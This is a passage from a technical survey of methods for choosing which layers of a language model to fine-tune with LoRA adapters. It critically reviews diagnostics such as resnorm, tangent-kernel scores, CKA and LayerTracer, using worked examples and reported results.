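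A large loss gradient at a layer means a small change to the layer's weights would change the loss a lot. But an adapter's gradient is proportional to the activations that feed it, so a layer can have a large gradient just because its activations are large. Xu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the gradient by the size of the activations, whereas the relative gradient norm in surgical fine-tuning divides by the size of the weights. The corrected gradient is the main component of their Layer Card, a record of measurements and trial results for a model's layers.

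The correction comes from a simplified case. Suppose an adapter adds θ·φ to the model's output, where φ is the layer's activation vector and θ holds the adapter's weights. If r is the error in the frozen model's output, training minimises

½ × average of (θ·φ − r)²

At θ = 0 the gradient is −c, where c is the average of φr. If Σ is the average of φφᵀ, the best weights are Σ⁻¹c, and they reduce the loss by ½cᵀΣ⁻¹c. The square root of cᵀΣ⁻¹c is the projected residual norm, or resnorm. It measures how much of the error this layer could correct by itself. Xu and colleagues approximate Σ with a single number, the activation energy E, which is the average squared size of the activations:

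resnorm ≈ ‖gradient‖ / √E

In an invented example, two layers have one adapter weight each, the starting loss is 20, and plain gradient descent trains each layer separately with a learning rate of 0.05.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 2 | 8 |
| Activation energy E | 0.25 | 16 |
| Resnorm | 4 | 2 |
| Largest possible fall in loss | 8 | 2 |
| Fall after 1 step | 0.2 | 1.9 |
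| Fall after 12 steps | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Fall after 100 steps | 7.4 | 2.0 |

The late layer is the better choice for runs of fewer than 12 steps, and the early layer is better for longer runs. The raw gradient ranks the late layer first, while the resnorm ranks the early layer first.

The early layer trains slowly because its adapter weight has to grow to 8 in small steps, while the late layer's weight only has to reach 0.5. A higher learning rate would fix this in the example, but not in a real layer whose activations are strong in some directions and weak in others, because a step large enough for the weak directions overshoots in the strong ones. Xu and colleagues found that this problem was worst in the GPT-2 layers with the highest resnorm. Noise is also more harmful in the early layer of the example. If both layers' gradients contain the same amount of it, fitting it adds 64 times as much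 loss there as in the late layer. A high score in an early layer can therefore mean a large possible gain that a normal training run won't reach.

### Why spreading layers might help

The separate gains add up only if the layers correct different errors. In the example, if the two layers' activations are uncorrelated, training both reduces the loss by 8 + 2 = 10. If their correlation is 0.5, the reduction is only 8, the same as training the early layer alone. If the correlation is −0.5, the reduction is 18.7.

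Xu and colleagues call this interaction coupling and measure it with a number ρ, which is 0 when the layers don't interact and 0.5 in the two correlated cases. They prove that, when the loss is close to quadratic and ρ is below 1, training a set of layers reduces the loss by at least

(sum of the separate gains) / (1 + ρ)

If neighbouring layers are the most strongly coupled, spreading the adapters out lowers ρ and raises this guaranteed minimum. It also lowers the maximum given by the proof, which is the same sum divided by 1 − ρ. The theorem therefore supports an even spread as a safe choice, but doesn't show that it is the best one.

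### The Layer Card in use

The Layer Card does not simply pick the layers with the highest resnorm. Its procedure has four steps:

1. On a reference dataset, measure each layer's resnorm, activation energy and compute cost.
2. Sort the layers into groups with high, middle and low resnorm.
3. Fine-tune adapters in each group separately and record the results.
4. On a new dataset, measure only the resnorm. If it ranks the layers almost as the reference dataset did (a rank correlation of 0.9, for example), use the recorded results to pick a group.

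In practice, the method mostly amounts to choosing between simple rules by trying them on another dataset in step 3. The 1.35 seconds that Xu and colleagues report for building a card on GPT-2 can't include these trial runs. The resnorm fell with depth in all four models they tested, so the high, middle and low groups are roughly the first, middle and last layers.

Xu and colleagues trained four layers of GPT-2 at a time on three datasets for turning structured data into sentences. Across two model sizes, training four middle layers worked best in four of six cases, and training four evenly spaced layers worked best in the other two. They report that the middle layers improved on the low layers by 111% on one dataset with GPT-2 Medium, but the low layers were the worst option. The improvement over four random layers was 11% with GPT-2 Medium and 1% with GPT-2 Large.

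The main result for a larger model comes from Qwen3-8B with LoRA in five layers. Training the last five was 55–75% faster than training every layer, but accuracy was 9–17% lower. The table gives all changes relative to LoRA in every layer.

| Test | Last five: speed | Last five: accuracy | First five: speed | First five: accuracy | Even spread: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | +64% | −12.9% | +45% | +7.8% | −2.8% |
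| HellaSwag (commonsense) | +55% | −16.8% | +32% | −11.1% | −11.5% |
| SVAMP (maths) | +60% | −9.6% | +42% | −9.6% | −8.4% |
| MathQA (maths) | +75% | −9.6% | +38% | −4.6% | −1.9% |

For the last five layers, the unit count predicts a gain of 76%, close to the best of these. For the first five, it predicts no gain, so the 32–45% gain must come from having fewer adapters. That effect is much larger than the one Zuo and colleagues measured. The first five layers also gave better accuracy than the last five on three tests and tied on the fourth.

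The results on LLaMA 2-7B are much less encouraging. LoRA in every layer scored 20.2% on GSM8K and 39.3% on SVAMP, while no choice of five layers scored above 8.8% on GSM8K or 10.7% on SVAMP. Xu and colleagues correctly describe this model as largely insensitive to placement on most tests, but on these two, five layers were far too few regardless of which were chosen.

Some evidence supports dividing by activation size, since Qwen3-8B's early layers had the smallest raw gradients on GSM8K but gave the best result. The resnorm is not a reliable guide by itself either, since GPT-2's highest-scoring layers did worse than its middle ones. Rank-1 adapters are a poor choice for measuring it. On GPT-2 Medium, the layer rankings from rank-1 and rank-4 adapters had correlations as low as 0.58, compared with at least 0.88 for ranks 4 and 8.

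### The neural tangent kernel

A resnorm rates one layer at a time, but an engineer has to choose a set. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, propose a score for whole sets. If fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, the model's output is close to a linear function of them:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

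Here θ₀ stands for the original weights. In this approximation, training depends on the neural tangent kernel, a matrix K with one entry for each pair of examples:

Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xⱼ)

The kernel entry for two examples is large when learning from one would strongly change the output for the other. Each layer has its own kernel, and the kernel for a set of layers is the sum of theirs, so one backward pass per example is enough to calculate the kernel for every possible set. To keep training in the range where the approximation works, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the original weights. Moderate penalties had little effect on accuracy.

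They prove that the final training error lies between two limits:

(σ‖Y‖ / (σ + λ_max))² and (σ‖Y‖ / (σ + λ_min))²

Y is the vector of labels, σ is the regularisation strength, and λ_max and λ_min are the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues. The labels affect the score only through their overall size, which is the same for every set of layers. Comparing sets therefore requires no labels, but the score doesn't measure whether a set suits these particular labels.

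The limits are weak in practice. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found that λ_min was almost always near zero, which makes the upper limit about ‖Y‖², the error from always predicting zero. They also propose using the condition number, (λ_max + σ) / (λ_min + σ), as a score, where lower should be better. When λ_min is near zero, this score increases with λ_max. But a larger λ_max also lowers the first limit, which would allow a smaller error. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether a large λ_max is good or bad, so support for the score has to come from the experiments.

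Those experiments used RoBERTa with rank-8 LoRA and calculated each kernel from 32 training examples. In CoLA, the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the other three datasets are about sentiment. Each cell gives the condition number, then accuracy after ten epochs, for adapters on the query and value matrices.

| Layers trained | CoLA | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
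| First | 11,618; 73.2% | 5,195; 83.5% | 274; 88.2% | 179; 89.6% |
| First and last | 9,490; 73.2% | 6,413; 82.8% | 4,167; 88.2% | 5,899; 89.5% |
| First, sixth and last | 7,503; 73.4% | 6,792; 82.7% | 1,336; 88.2% | 1,277; 89.5% |

Within each dataset, the accuracies differ by less than a point, so a diagnostic has very little to predict. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues caution that comparing sets with different numbers of parameters is unfair, because σ should change too. The score did better at comparing datasets. With the first and last layers trained, it ranked the four datasets in the same order as their evaluation losses. That helps predict which task will be hard, but not which layers to train for a given task.

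A more relevant test compared several candidate sets on CoLA and SST-2. On both datasets, the set that ranked best by eigenvalues also had the lowest training error, but two successes are weak evidence for a selection method. The measurement took 33 to 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took between three minutes and almost 13 hours.

### Similarity between a layer's input and output

Ogawa and colleagues use no gradients. They score layer i by how much it changes the representation:

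score = 1 − CKA(Rᵢ₋₁, Rᵢ)

Rᵢ₋₁ and Rᵢ are the layer's input and output activations over a set of examples. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) checks whether examples that are close together in one are also close together in the other. A CKA of 1 means the layer left this pattern unchanged. The method uses one vector per example, which for most language models is the last token's, and trains the highest-scoring layers.

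The reasoning is that the layers that change the representation most also contribute most to the task. As with ablation, a layer that contributes a lot may already work well.

With half the layers trained, DeBERTa averaged 88.2 on GLUE, compared with 88.5 for LoRA in every layer. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which handles images as well as text, scored 79.3% on science questions, compared with 79.5%. RoBERTa lost 2.5 points on GLUE. More than half of that loss came from RTE, one of the eight tasks, where accuracy fell from 86.6% to 74.5%.

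On the four maths and coding tests, the selected half of the layers beat full-depth LoRA every time with LLaMA 2-7B and Mistral-7B, but lost every time with Gemma-7B. With PiSSA, generally the stronger baseline, it won only 5 of 12 comparisons. Differences in training code could explain some of the wins here too.

Ogawa and colleagues also varied the number of selected layers in RoBERTa. The GLUE average was 78.7 with one selected layer, 83.7 with three, 84.7 with six and 85.0 with nine. Doubling the rank in the six selected layers, which gave them as many parameters as ordinary LoRA in all 12, raised the average by only 0.1. On this model, larger adapters in the selected layers did not make up for having none in the other six.

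### Weight statistics and tolerance to noise

Researchers can score layers without running the model. In *Pre-PEFT Probing*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined the weights of the vision encoders in InternVL2-1B (24 layers) and Qwen2.5-VL-3B (32 layers). These encoders turn an image into vectors for a language model. (Despite the title, the paper doesn't use linear probes.) For the query, key and value matrices in every layer, they computed several measures of size, along with the condition number, which here is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest.

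They also disturbed the layers and recorded how far benchmark scores fell. One kind of disturbance mixes the normal query, key and value outputs with those of a low-rank copy, to imitate an adapter. Their rule is to train the layers whose disturbance lowered scores the least.

That is close to the opposite of Adaptive-LoRA's rule, which trains the layers whose removal changes the answer most. Both rules are plausible, since a layer that tolerates noise may also tolerate an adapter, and a layer with a large effect may be important for the task. But adding noise to a layer and zeroing it both disturb the layer, and if they rank a model's layers similarly, the two rules will select nearly opposite sets.

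Xia and colleagues report that the layers most tolerant of noise usually had larger weights, higher condition numbers and larger gains from training, but they give no correlation coefficients. The gains were very small. On MMStar, a general test of image understanding, InternVL2-1B scored about 43% to 44% with LoRA in a single layer, depending on the layer. It scored 43.6% both with LoRA in every layer and with no training. Repeated runs varied by around 0.3 points, so much of the difference between layers could be random variation. The paper also reports 45.7% for the untrained model in the noise experiments, so the test conditions probably differed.

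The most convincing gain is on six other benchmarks combined, where LoRA in one early layer of InternVL2-1B raised accuracy by 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.6). This shows that training that layer helped, but not that it was a better choice than another layer. Xia and colleagues also tested simple rules for choosing five layers and found almost no benefit. Training the first five gained 0.07 points on InternVL2-1B, and training the middle five gained 0.34 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They give no score for five layers chosen by their own measure, which an engineer would need to compare it with these rules.

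### Where fine-tuning changes the model

Another approach is to fine-tune a model once, see which layers changed, and train those layers next time. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured these changes in 240 runs on 15 models, all but two of them transformers, with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa compared each model's activations before and after training at seven depths and fitted a line to the differences. A positive slope means the representation changed more near the output.

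The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard runs. The final layer accounted for 98% of the total change in GPT-2, 47% in Pythia and 41% in BERT-base.

This looks like a reason to train the last layers, but they may change most only because they take larger steps. To test that, Billa rescaled every update so that each layer moved by the same fraction of its size, while keeping the update's direction:

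‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001

The outcome depended on whether the model used sequential or parallel blocks. In sequential blocks, the MLP receives the attention part's output, as in the layer formulas given earlier, while in parallel blocks both parts receive the same input. With equal steps, smaller models with sequential blocks kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 cases, but those with parallel blocks kept a clearly positive slope in only 2 of 8. The table shows the slopes for ordinary next-token training.

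| Model | Block type | Standard slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Sequential | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.18–0.22 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.13–0.17 | 0.27 |

The last two rows show the opposite pattern, so block type is not a reliable guide. Even a positive slope under equal steps is hard to interpret, because updating one layer changes the input to every later layer. Changes can therefore build up towards the output even if no late layer is special.

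Billa also tested whether the layers that change most are good places for adapters. With the same number of parameters, Mamba, a non-transformer, reached a lower loss with adapters in its high-change layers than in random layers in five of six comparisons. On BERT-base, the high-change layers did better than random ones on one training task and worse on two. Spreading the same number of parameters over smaller adapters in every layer matched or beat both choices on average for all six combinations of model and task. This is fairly direct evidence against concentrating adapters where the change is largest, at least in small models, and it is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' case for training the middle layers.

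### What each measure needs

None of these studies compares its method of choosing layers with a linear probe or an ablation. Xia and colleagues come closest, comparing weight statistics with noise tests. Billa also deletes from BERT-base's activations the directions that carry concepts such as negation, but does not use the results to place adapters. The test of IFCLoRA against gradient-based ranks therefore remains one of the few direct comparisons between the two kinds of diagnostic.

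| Measure | Labels | Computation | What its authors compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resnorm (Xu and colleagues) | Yes, though ordinary text supplies its own next-token targets | Forward and backward passes; the full Layer Card adds trial runs | Raw gradients, random layers, even spread |
| Tangent kernel (Rahimi Afzal and colleagues) | No | Forward and backward passes | Results from a few candidate sets |
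| Input-output similarity (Ogawa and colleagues) | No | Forward passes | Fisher scores and fixed rules |
| Weight size and condition number (Xia and colleagues) | No | No passes | Noise tests and single-layer training |
| Tolerance to noise (Xia and colleagues) | Yes, to score the benchmarks | Forward passes | Weight statistics and single-layer training |
| Change during fine-tuning (Billa) | Whatever the training task needs | A complete training run | Random layers and every layer |

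## Turning layer scores into a training plan

A diagnostic gives every layer a score, but an engineer still has to decide what to do with the scores. There are four main choices:

- train the high-scoring layers, or protect them by freezing them
- take a fixed number of layers, or take every layer above a threshold
- make each layer either trained or frozen, or vary the rank of its adapter
- treat the scores as independent, or allow for layers that do overlapping work

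In an invented example, a diagnostic scores the layers of an eight-layer model by how much they affect the current answer:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The same scores can support very different plans:

| Plan | Layers trained | LoRA compute per example |
|---|---|---|
| Train the top three | 1, 7, 8 | 16 units |
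| Train every layer above 0.25 | 1, 6, 7, 8 | 16 units |
| Freeze every layer above 0.25 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 units |
| Share a total rank of 64 in proportion to the scores | All, with ranks 12, 3, 1, 1, 3, 9, 19, 12 | 16 units |

Choosing a fixed number of layers, as Adaptive-LoRA does with its top 30%, makes the adapter's size predictable, while a threshold lets the number vary between tasks. If every score were half as large on a second task, the top-three rule would train the same layers, but the 0.25 threshold would train only layer 7. A threshold makes sense only if scores are comparable between tasks, so that lower scores mean the task needs less change.

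Neither rule accounts for compute. Layer 1 scores only slightly higher than layer 6, but training layer 6 instead would reduce the compute for the top-three plan from 16 units to 11, because the backward pass could stop at layer 6.

Varying each adapter's rank with its layer's score limits the damage from a wrong score, because a layer scored too low still gets a small adapter. However, it doesn't shorten the backward pass if every layer has an adapter.

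Overlap between layers is harder to deal with. Xu and colleagues' coupling measure estimates whether layers such as 7 and 8 would correct the same errors. An engineer could also train the best-scoring layer briefly, score the others again and repeat, but that takes several training runs. A simpler safeguard is a quota that spreads the trained parameters over the network.

### LayerTracer

The most important decision is whether to train or freeze the high-scoring layers, because it can reverse the plan. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) froze them in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*. Their diagnostic, LayerTracer, is for continued pre-training, which means training a language model further on a large amount of plain text. They computed its two metrics on 500 short word puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few example pairs, such as hot and cold, and then a single word whose pair the model must complete.

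The first metric, Task Particle, looks for the layers where the answer forms. It takes the model's own most likely next token and feeds the running representation after each layer l straight into the output head. This gives a probability P(l) for that token at every depth. The score is the relative change from one layer to the next:

Ratio(l) = |P(l) − P(l−1)| / (P(l) + 0.000001)

Wu and colleagues define the Task Particle as every layer with a ratio above zero. That definition includes any layer that changes the probability at all, so in practice they look at where the ratio is largest. In Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, it was largest in the deep layers, near the output.

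The formula also treats rises and falls differently. A layer that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.67, while one that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.2 scores 2. A high score can therefore come from a layer that makes the answer less likely.

The second metric, Layer-wise Sensitivity, zeroes the vectors of the example pairs after layer l, leaves the query's vectors alone, and runs the remaining layers. JS(l) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities change as a result. The score is again a relative change between neighbouring layers:

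ΔJS(l) = |JS(l) − JS(l−1)| / (JS(l−1) + 0.000001)

This score shows where the damage from zeroing the examples changes suddenly, which may not be where the damage is greatest. If zeroing them did equally severe damage at every depth, the score would be zero throughout. The scores were highest in the shallow layers, near the input.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the shallow layers can absorb new material and that the deep layers, which carry out the task, should stay frozen. Their measurement doesn't establish that the shallow layers can absorb new material, because it removes context without changing any weights. Freezing the deep layers makes sense only if the model already does the task well.

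Adaptive-LoRA uses the opposite rule and trains the layers with the most effect on the answer. Even so, the two methods may train some of the same layers, because Adaptive-LoRA also tends to select the first ones.

### Testing the plan on Chinese exam questions

To test their rule, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, on 262 billion tokens of Chinese text. They trained all the weights in the first 14 layers, the last 14 layers or the whole model. C-Eval and CMMLU are sets of four-option Chinese exam questions, so guessing scores 25%.

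| Layers trained | C-Eval (%) | CMMLU (%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half (shallow) | 29.4 | 28.3 | 107 hours |
| All | 26.6 | 25.1 | 141 hours |
| Second half (deep) | 25.4 | 25.2 | 112 hours |

These scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Wu and colleagues used C-Eval's validation set, which has 1,346 questions, so each C-Eval score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Only the model with a trained first half is clearly above 25%. It beats full training by about three points on both tests, so luck in the choice of questions is a less likely explanation. However, each plan had only one training run. Wu and colleagues report a standard deviation of zero, but they calculated it by evaluating the same finished models five times with no randomness, so it doesn't cover variation between training runs.

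They give no score for the untouched model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the model's developers, doesn't include C-Eval or CMMLU in its evaluation of base models. Two other teams tested Qwen3-0.6B. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives 54.7% on C-Eval and 53.3% on CMMLU, and the *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) gives 57.0% and 52.4%.

The MNN-Pocket evaluation put five worked examples in each prompt, while Wu and colleagues used none. The examples are unlikely to explain the whole difference, though. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* also gives scores of about 44% on both tests for the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, which had no examples but could reason before answering.

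The most likely explanation is that all three plans destroyed much of what the model knew and training the first half destroyed slightly less. The sample answers support this. Wu and colleagues list one answer from the first-half model as a good case, although it wrongly describes Shanghai as "The capital of China after 1949".

If so, the experiment compares how much damage the three plans do and gives no evidence that any of them taught the model something useful. The model would have scored better if it had been left alone. Wu and colleagues would need to run the untouched model through their version of the tests to rule out the other possibility, that this version gives low scores to any small model.

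The experiment also provides little evidence about LayerTracer's scores, because training the first half is a simple rule that needs no diagnostic. Wu and colleagues did use the scores to compare three split points, calculating how well each one put sensitive layers in the trained part and task layers in the frozen part. The result was 0.004 for training the first third, 0.138 for the first half and 0.392 for the first two thirds. Training the first two thirds was therefore the best plan by this measure, but they did not test it.

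The training times don't fit the usual compute count either. For full-weight training, the count is 84 units for all 28 layers, 70 for the first half and 56 for the second half, so the second half should have trained fastest. One possible reason is that the input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) were still training. Qwen3-0.6B uses the same weights for its embeddings and its output head, so if the head is left trainable, the backward pass has to run through every frozen layer to reach the embeddings.

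Wu and colleagues also joined layers from Qwen3 to layers from Nemotron, a model with a different design. When they scored the models by the probabilities of the four answer options, the hybrid with Qwen3's layers in the deep half reached 29.7% on C-Eval, and the hybrid with them in the shallow half reached 25.5%. The paper is inconsistent about which half of the second hybrid it trained, so the position of the Qwen3 layers may not be the only cause of the gap.

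### Protecting general knowledge with a penalty

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, also tried to protect what a model already knows, but located that knowledge at the other end of the network. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to some input tokens, restores the clean activation at one layer, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability comes back. In Llama 2-7B, restoring the lower layers had the largest effect. In versions of the model already fine-tuned for maths or code, the effect was larger in higher layers.

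Their method, L2-LoRA, freezes no additional layers. It puts adapters in the usual places and adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss + η × sum over layers of sₗ‖ΔWₗ‖²

Here ΔWₗ is the change the adapter makes to layer l, sₗ is the layer's tracing score, and η sets the overall strength. A layer with a high score can still change, but only if the change reduces the loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

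To avoid the computation that tracing requires, Zhang, Xie and Zhang replace the measured scores with a fixed schedule based on layer depth, following the pattern suggested by the diagnostic. The penalty is strongest in the first third of the layers, falls steeply across the middle third, and stays at its minimum in the last third.

In their most useful test, which used no penalty, they trained a 32-layer model for maths, starting with either its bottom two or top two layers and then adding more. AddSub is a set of simple arithmetic problems.

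| Number of layers trained | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the bottom: MMLU (%) | 44.0 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| From the bottom: AddSub (%) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 11.1 |
| From the top: MMLU (%) | 44.0 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 |
| From the top: AddSub (%) | 3.3 | 13.4 | 14.7 | 17.2 |

Training the top layers taught the model more arithmetic, with almost no loss of general knowledge. This result is the opposite of LayerTracer's advice, and the evidence is stronger because the table includes scores for the untouched model. The two experiments differ in model, training data and number of layers trained, so both results could be correct. But an engineer can't assume that protecting general knowledge always means freezing the same end of the network.

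The evidence for the complete method is less clear. Llama-7B scored 29.8% on MMLU before fine-tuning on commonsense questions and 28.3% after fine-tuning with L2-LoRA. The paper gives ordinary LoRA's score after the same training as 23.1% in one table and 25.7% in another, so L2-LoRA's advantage is either 5.2 or 2.6 points. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and even the original model was less than five points above that. After further training on maths and then on instructions, LoRA scored 23.3% and L2-LoRA 23.6%. Both scores are below the level of guessing, so neither model had any measurable knowledge left on this test.

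L2-LoRA also did better on the new tasks, scoring 65.3% on GSM8K compared with 60.6% for LoRA. But Zhang, Xie and Zhang don't compare it with an equal penalty on every layer, so the benefits could come from having any penalty, rather than from protecting some layers more than others.

### Freezing the useful parts of every layer

*LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice inside each layer. It scores the rows of the matrix that produces each MLP's output by how much they contribute to the model's answers on MMLU. It then trains the lowest-scoring rows, usually 10–30% of them and the same number in every layer, and freezes everything else.

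Wang, Ping and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to call software tools. LoKI with 30% of the rows scored 58.9% on the new task, about the same as LoRA (58.3%) and DoRA (58.9%), but the model forgot much less with LoKI. Across six general tests, its scores fell by an average of 1.2% of their original values with LoKI, compared with 4.9% with DoRA and 16.1% with LoRA.

A second experiment tested how much the choice of rows mattered. Wang, Ping and colleagues trained 10% of the rows in a half-billion-parameter model and measured the average fall in general scores:

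| Rows trained | Average fall |
|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring, same number in every layer | 8.9% |
| Lowest-scoring in the whole model | 30.5% |
| Highest-scoring in the whole model | 39.0% |

Choosing low-scoring rows over high-scoring ones reduced the fall by about 9 points, and adding the quota reduced it by another 22. The quota probably helped more because the highest- and lowest-scoring rows tend to be in the same layers, so picking either extreme across the whole model concentrates training in a few layers. The experiment doesn't include a random choice of rows with the same quota, which might do nearly as well as LoKI.

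The learning rate may also have had a large effect. In the same model, training 30% of the rows led to an average fall of only 0.5%, much less than training 10% did. Wang, Ping and colleagues attribute the smaller fall to the lower learning rate they used for the larger selection.

LoKI trains part of every layer, so it doesn't shorten the backward pass. Its practical advantage is that an engineer can calculate the scores once and reuse them for every later task, because they reflect the model's general knowledge and don't depend on the new task. A method that selects layers by their importance to a particular task has to repeat its measurements each time.

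### From ten observations to adapter ranks

In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) describe a complete process for turning measurements into adapter ranks. They study five models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements, and they divide each model into three to six regions. The largest model, OpenVLA-OFT, has 7 billion parameters and six regions: two image encoders, a projector that connects them to a language model, the early and late parts of that language model, and an action head that produces the movements.

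They first measured how much each region needed to change, by training it alone on the new setting until it stopped improving:

cost = ‖new weights − old weights‖ / ‖old weights‖

This measures how far the weights moved, though it agreed fairly well with how much success each region recovered (median rank correlation of 0.87). The regions affected depended on what had changed, much as in surgical fine-tuning. Changes in appearance mainly affected the image encoders, reworded instructions mainly affected the language model, and new objects affected the image encoders and the action head.

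Measuring the cost takes one training run per region. The diagnostic tries to predict it from ten unlabelled observations, which are images and instructions from the new setting without examples of the correct movements. Each region's score has two parts:

D = w × comparison + (1 − w) × sensitivity

The comparison part is (1 − CKA) × F. CKA measures how similar the region's activations are to stored activations from the original setting, and F measures how sensitive the model's training loss is to the region's weights. A region gets a high score if its activations have changed and its weights strongly affect the loss.

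The sensitivity part needs no stored data. It treats the model's own predicted movements as the correct answer and measures the size of the resulting gradient in each region. For OpenVLA-OFT, this would make the error exactly zero, so Syed and colleagues add a little random noise to the target. For two of the other models, this part also includes how much the activations vary when random units are switched off.

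The weight w is close to 1 when the new activations are distributed similarly to the stored ones, and falls towards 0 as the distributions become less similar. The stored data therefore affects the score less when the new setting is very different.

Syed and colleagues scale both parts using fixed maximum values from earlier calibration runs. A mild change in the setting can therefore give every region a low score, which makes an absolute threshold reasonable. With a budget of P parameters, the rank of region r is

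- 0 if D(r) < 0.1, so the region stays frozen
- otherwise D(r) / (sum of all scores) × P / c(r), rounded down but at least 1

where c(r) is the number of parameters that one unit of rank takes in that region. An invented example with a budget of 16 million parameters shows how this works:

| Region | Score | Parameters per unit of rank | Share of budget | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 0.60 | 200,000 | 9.6 million | 48 |
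| Action head | 0.20 | 50,000 | 3.2 million | 64 |
| Language model | 0.15 | 500,000 | 2.4 million | 4 |
| Projector | 0.05 | 20,000 | None | 0 |

The remaining 1.2 million parameters go to the highest-scoring region, the image encoder, which raises its rank to 54. The action head still has a higher rank, although its score is a third as large, because each unit of rank takes fewer parameters there. The formula makes the number of parameters proportional to the score, so the order of the ranks can differ from the order of the scores.

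Without a fixed budget, the rank is 32 × D(r), rounded down. In the example this gives ranks of 19, 6 and 4, and a milder change would give smaller adapters. The final step is ordinary LoRA training on about 20 demonstrations per task, so only the diagnostic works without labels.

### How well the robot plan worked

The predicted scores had a median rank correlation of 0.91 with the measured costs. The comparison part alone reached 0.77 and the sensitivity part alone 0.82, so combining them helped. But each correlation covers only three to six regions, which is a much easier test than ranking 36 layers. With three regions, a random guess gets the order exactly right one time in six.

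Syed and colleagues then measured success on simulated tasks in which the appearance, layout, objects and instructions had all changed. The table shows the results for OpenVLA-OFT.

| Plan | Adapter parameters | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 23.4 |
| Random allocation | 16 million | 42.8 |
| All in the region with the highest measured cost | 16 million | 56.1 |
| Uniform LoRA | 16 million | 62.4 |
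| AdaLoRA, which adjusts ranks during training | 16 million | 67.3 |
| Allocation by the diagnostic | 16 million | 73.4 |
| Allocation by measured cost (oracle) | 16 million | 73.8 |
| Uniform LoRA, rank 32 | About 32 million | 71.2 |

The diagnostic beat uniform LoRA by 11 points at the same budget and came within half a point of the oracle allocation. On the other four models, it beat uniform LoRA by 11 to 13 points. The oracle isn't a true upper limit, because it is based on how far the weights moved rather than how well different allocations performed.

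Random allocation is a weak baseline here, and uniform LoRA is a better one. Random sets of layers often did quite well in the language-model studies, but here a random plan can leave the action head or an image encoder with almost no capacity, and no other region does the same job. Putting all the capacity in one region did worse than uniform LoRA, but the test changed every kind of input at once, which is the hardest case for a single-region plan.

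Freezing regions did not clearly improve success. Success was 71.0% without the threshold, not significantly different from the 73.4% with it. A threshold of 0.3 lowered success to 65.7%, so freezing too much was worse than freezing nothing. Using one observation instead of ten also lowered success, to 64.2%, barely above uniform LoRA.

The 11-point gain matters less if the parameter budget can grow. Uniform LoRA with twice as many parameters scored 71.2%, only 2.2 points below the diagnostic's plan, and the extra 16 million parameters are about 0.2% of a 7-billion-parameter model. Syed and colleagues also tuned one learning rate for all the LoRA configurations, so the smaller uniform adapters might have done better with a learning rate tuned for them.

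On a physical robot arm, training took 20 minutes with the diagnostic's plan and 22 minutes with uniform LoRA at rank 32. The diagnostic took about 90 seconds, which offset most of the time saved.

The physical tests, with 30 attempts each, included the method's best and worst cases. With newly worded instructions, the diagnostic produced an adapter of only 3.1 million parameters, mostly by assigning rank 3 to the late part of the language model. The robot succeeded 21 times with this adapter, compared with 7 for a uniform adapter of about the same size, 18 for uniform LoRA with 110 million parameters and 22 for full fine-tuning.

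The diagnostic did not help with the spatial change, in which other objects partly hid the target. The plan succeeded 16 times, compared with 15 for uniform LoRA at a similar budget and 19 for AdaLoRA. None of the allocation methods was clearly better than the others. The scores were spread across the middle and late parts of the image encoders, with no region standing out. Syed and colleagues conclude that the diagnostic helps when the scores are concentrated in a few regions. An engineer could check the scores before training and use uniform LoRA if they are nearly equal, but one failure doesn't show how unequal they need to be for the diagnostic to help.

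These results can't be applied directly to choosing layers in a language model. An image encoder and an action head do different jobs, so a change in lighting gives a clear reason to adapt one more than the other, but the layers of a language model share one design and work on the same running representation. Even in OpenVLA-OFT, the diagnostic divides the language model into only two regions, so it can indicate whether to favour the early or the late part, but not which layers within that part to train. Choosing 8 layers out of 36 would need smaller regions, which Syed and colleagues avoided because the measurements would take longer and become noisier.

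## Where information is found and where a change works best

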